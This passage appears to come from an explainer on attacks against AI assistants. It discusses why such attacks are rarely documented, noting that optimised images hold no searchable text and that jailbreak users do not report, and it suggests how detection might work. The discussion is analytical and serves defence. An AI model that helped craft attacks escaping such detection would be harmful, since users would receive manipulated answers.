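The lack of documented cases suggests that these attacks are rare, but it is weaker evidence that they never happen. A person who receives a false answer about an ordinary-looking photograph will probably blame the assistant, since it also makes mistakes without being attacked. A user who succeeds with a jailbreak has no reason to report it. Security companies can search web pages for suspicious sentences, as Unit 42 did, but an optimised image contains no sentence to search for. Attacks for profit may be easier to detect, since a shopping platform could compare its assistant's description of a product photograph with the seller's description and have a person check the mismatches.
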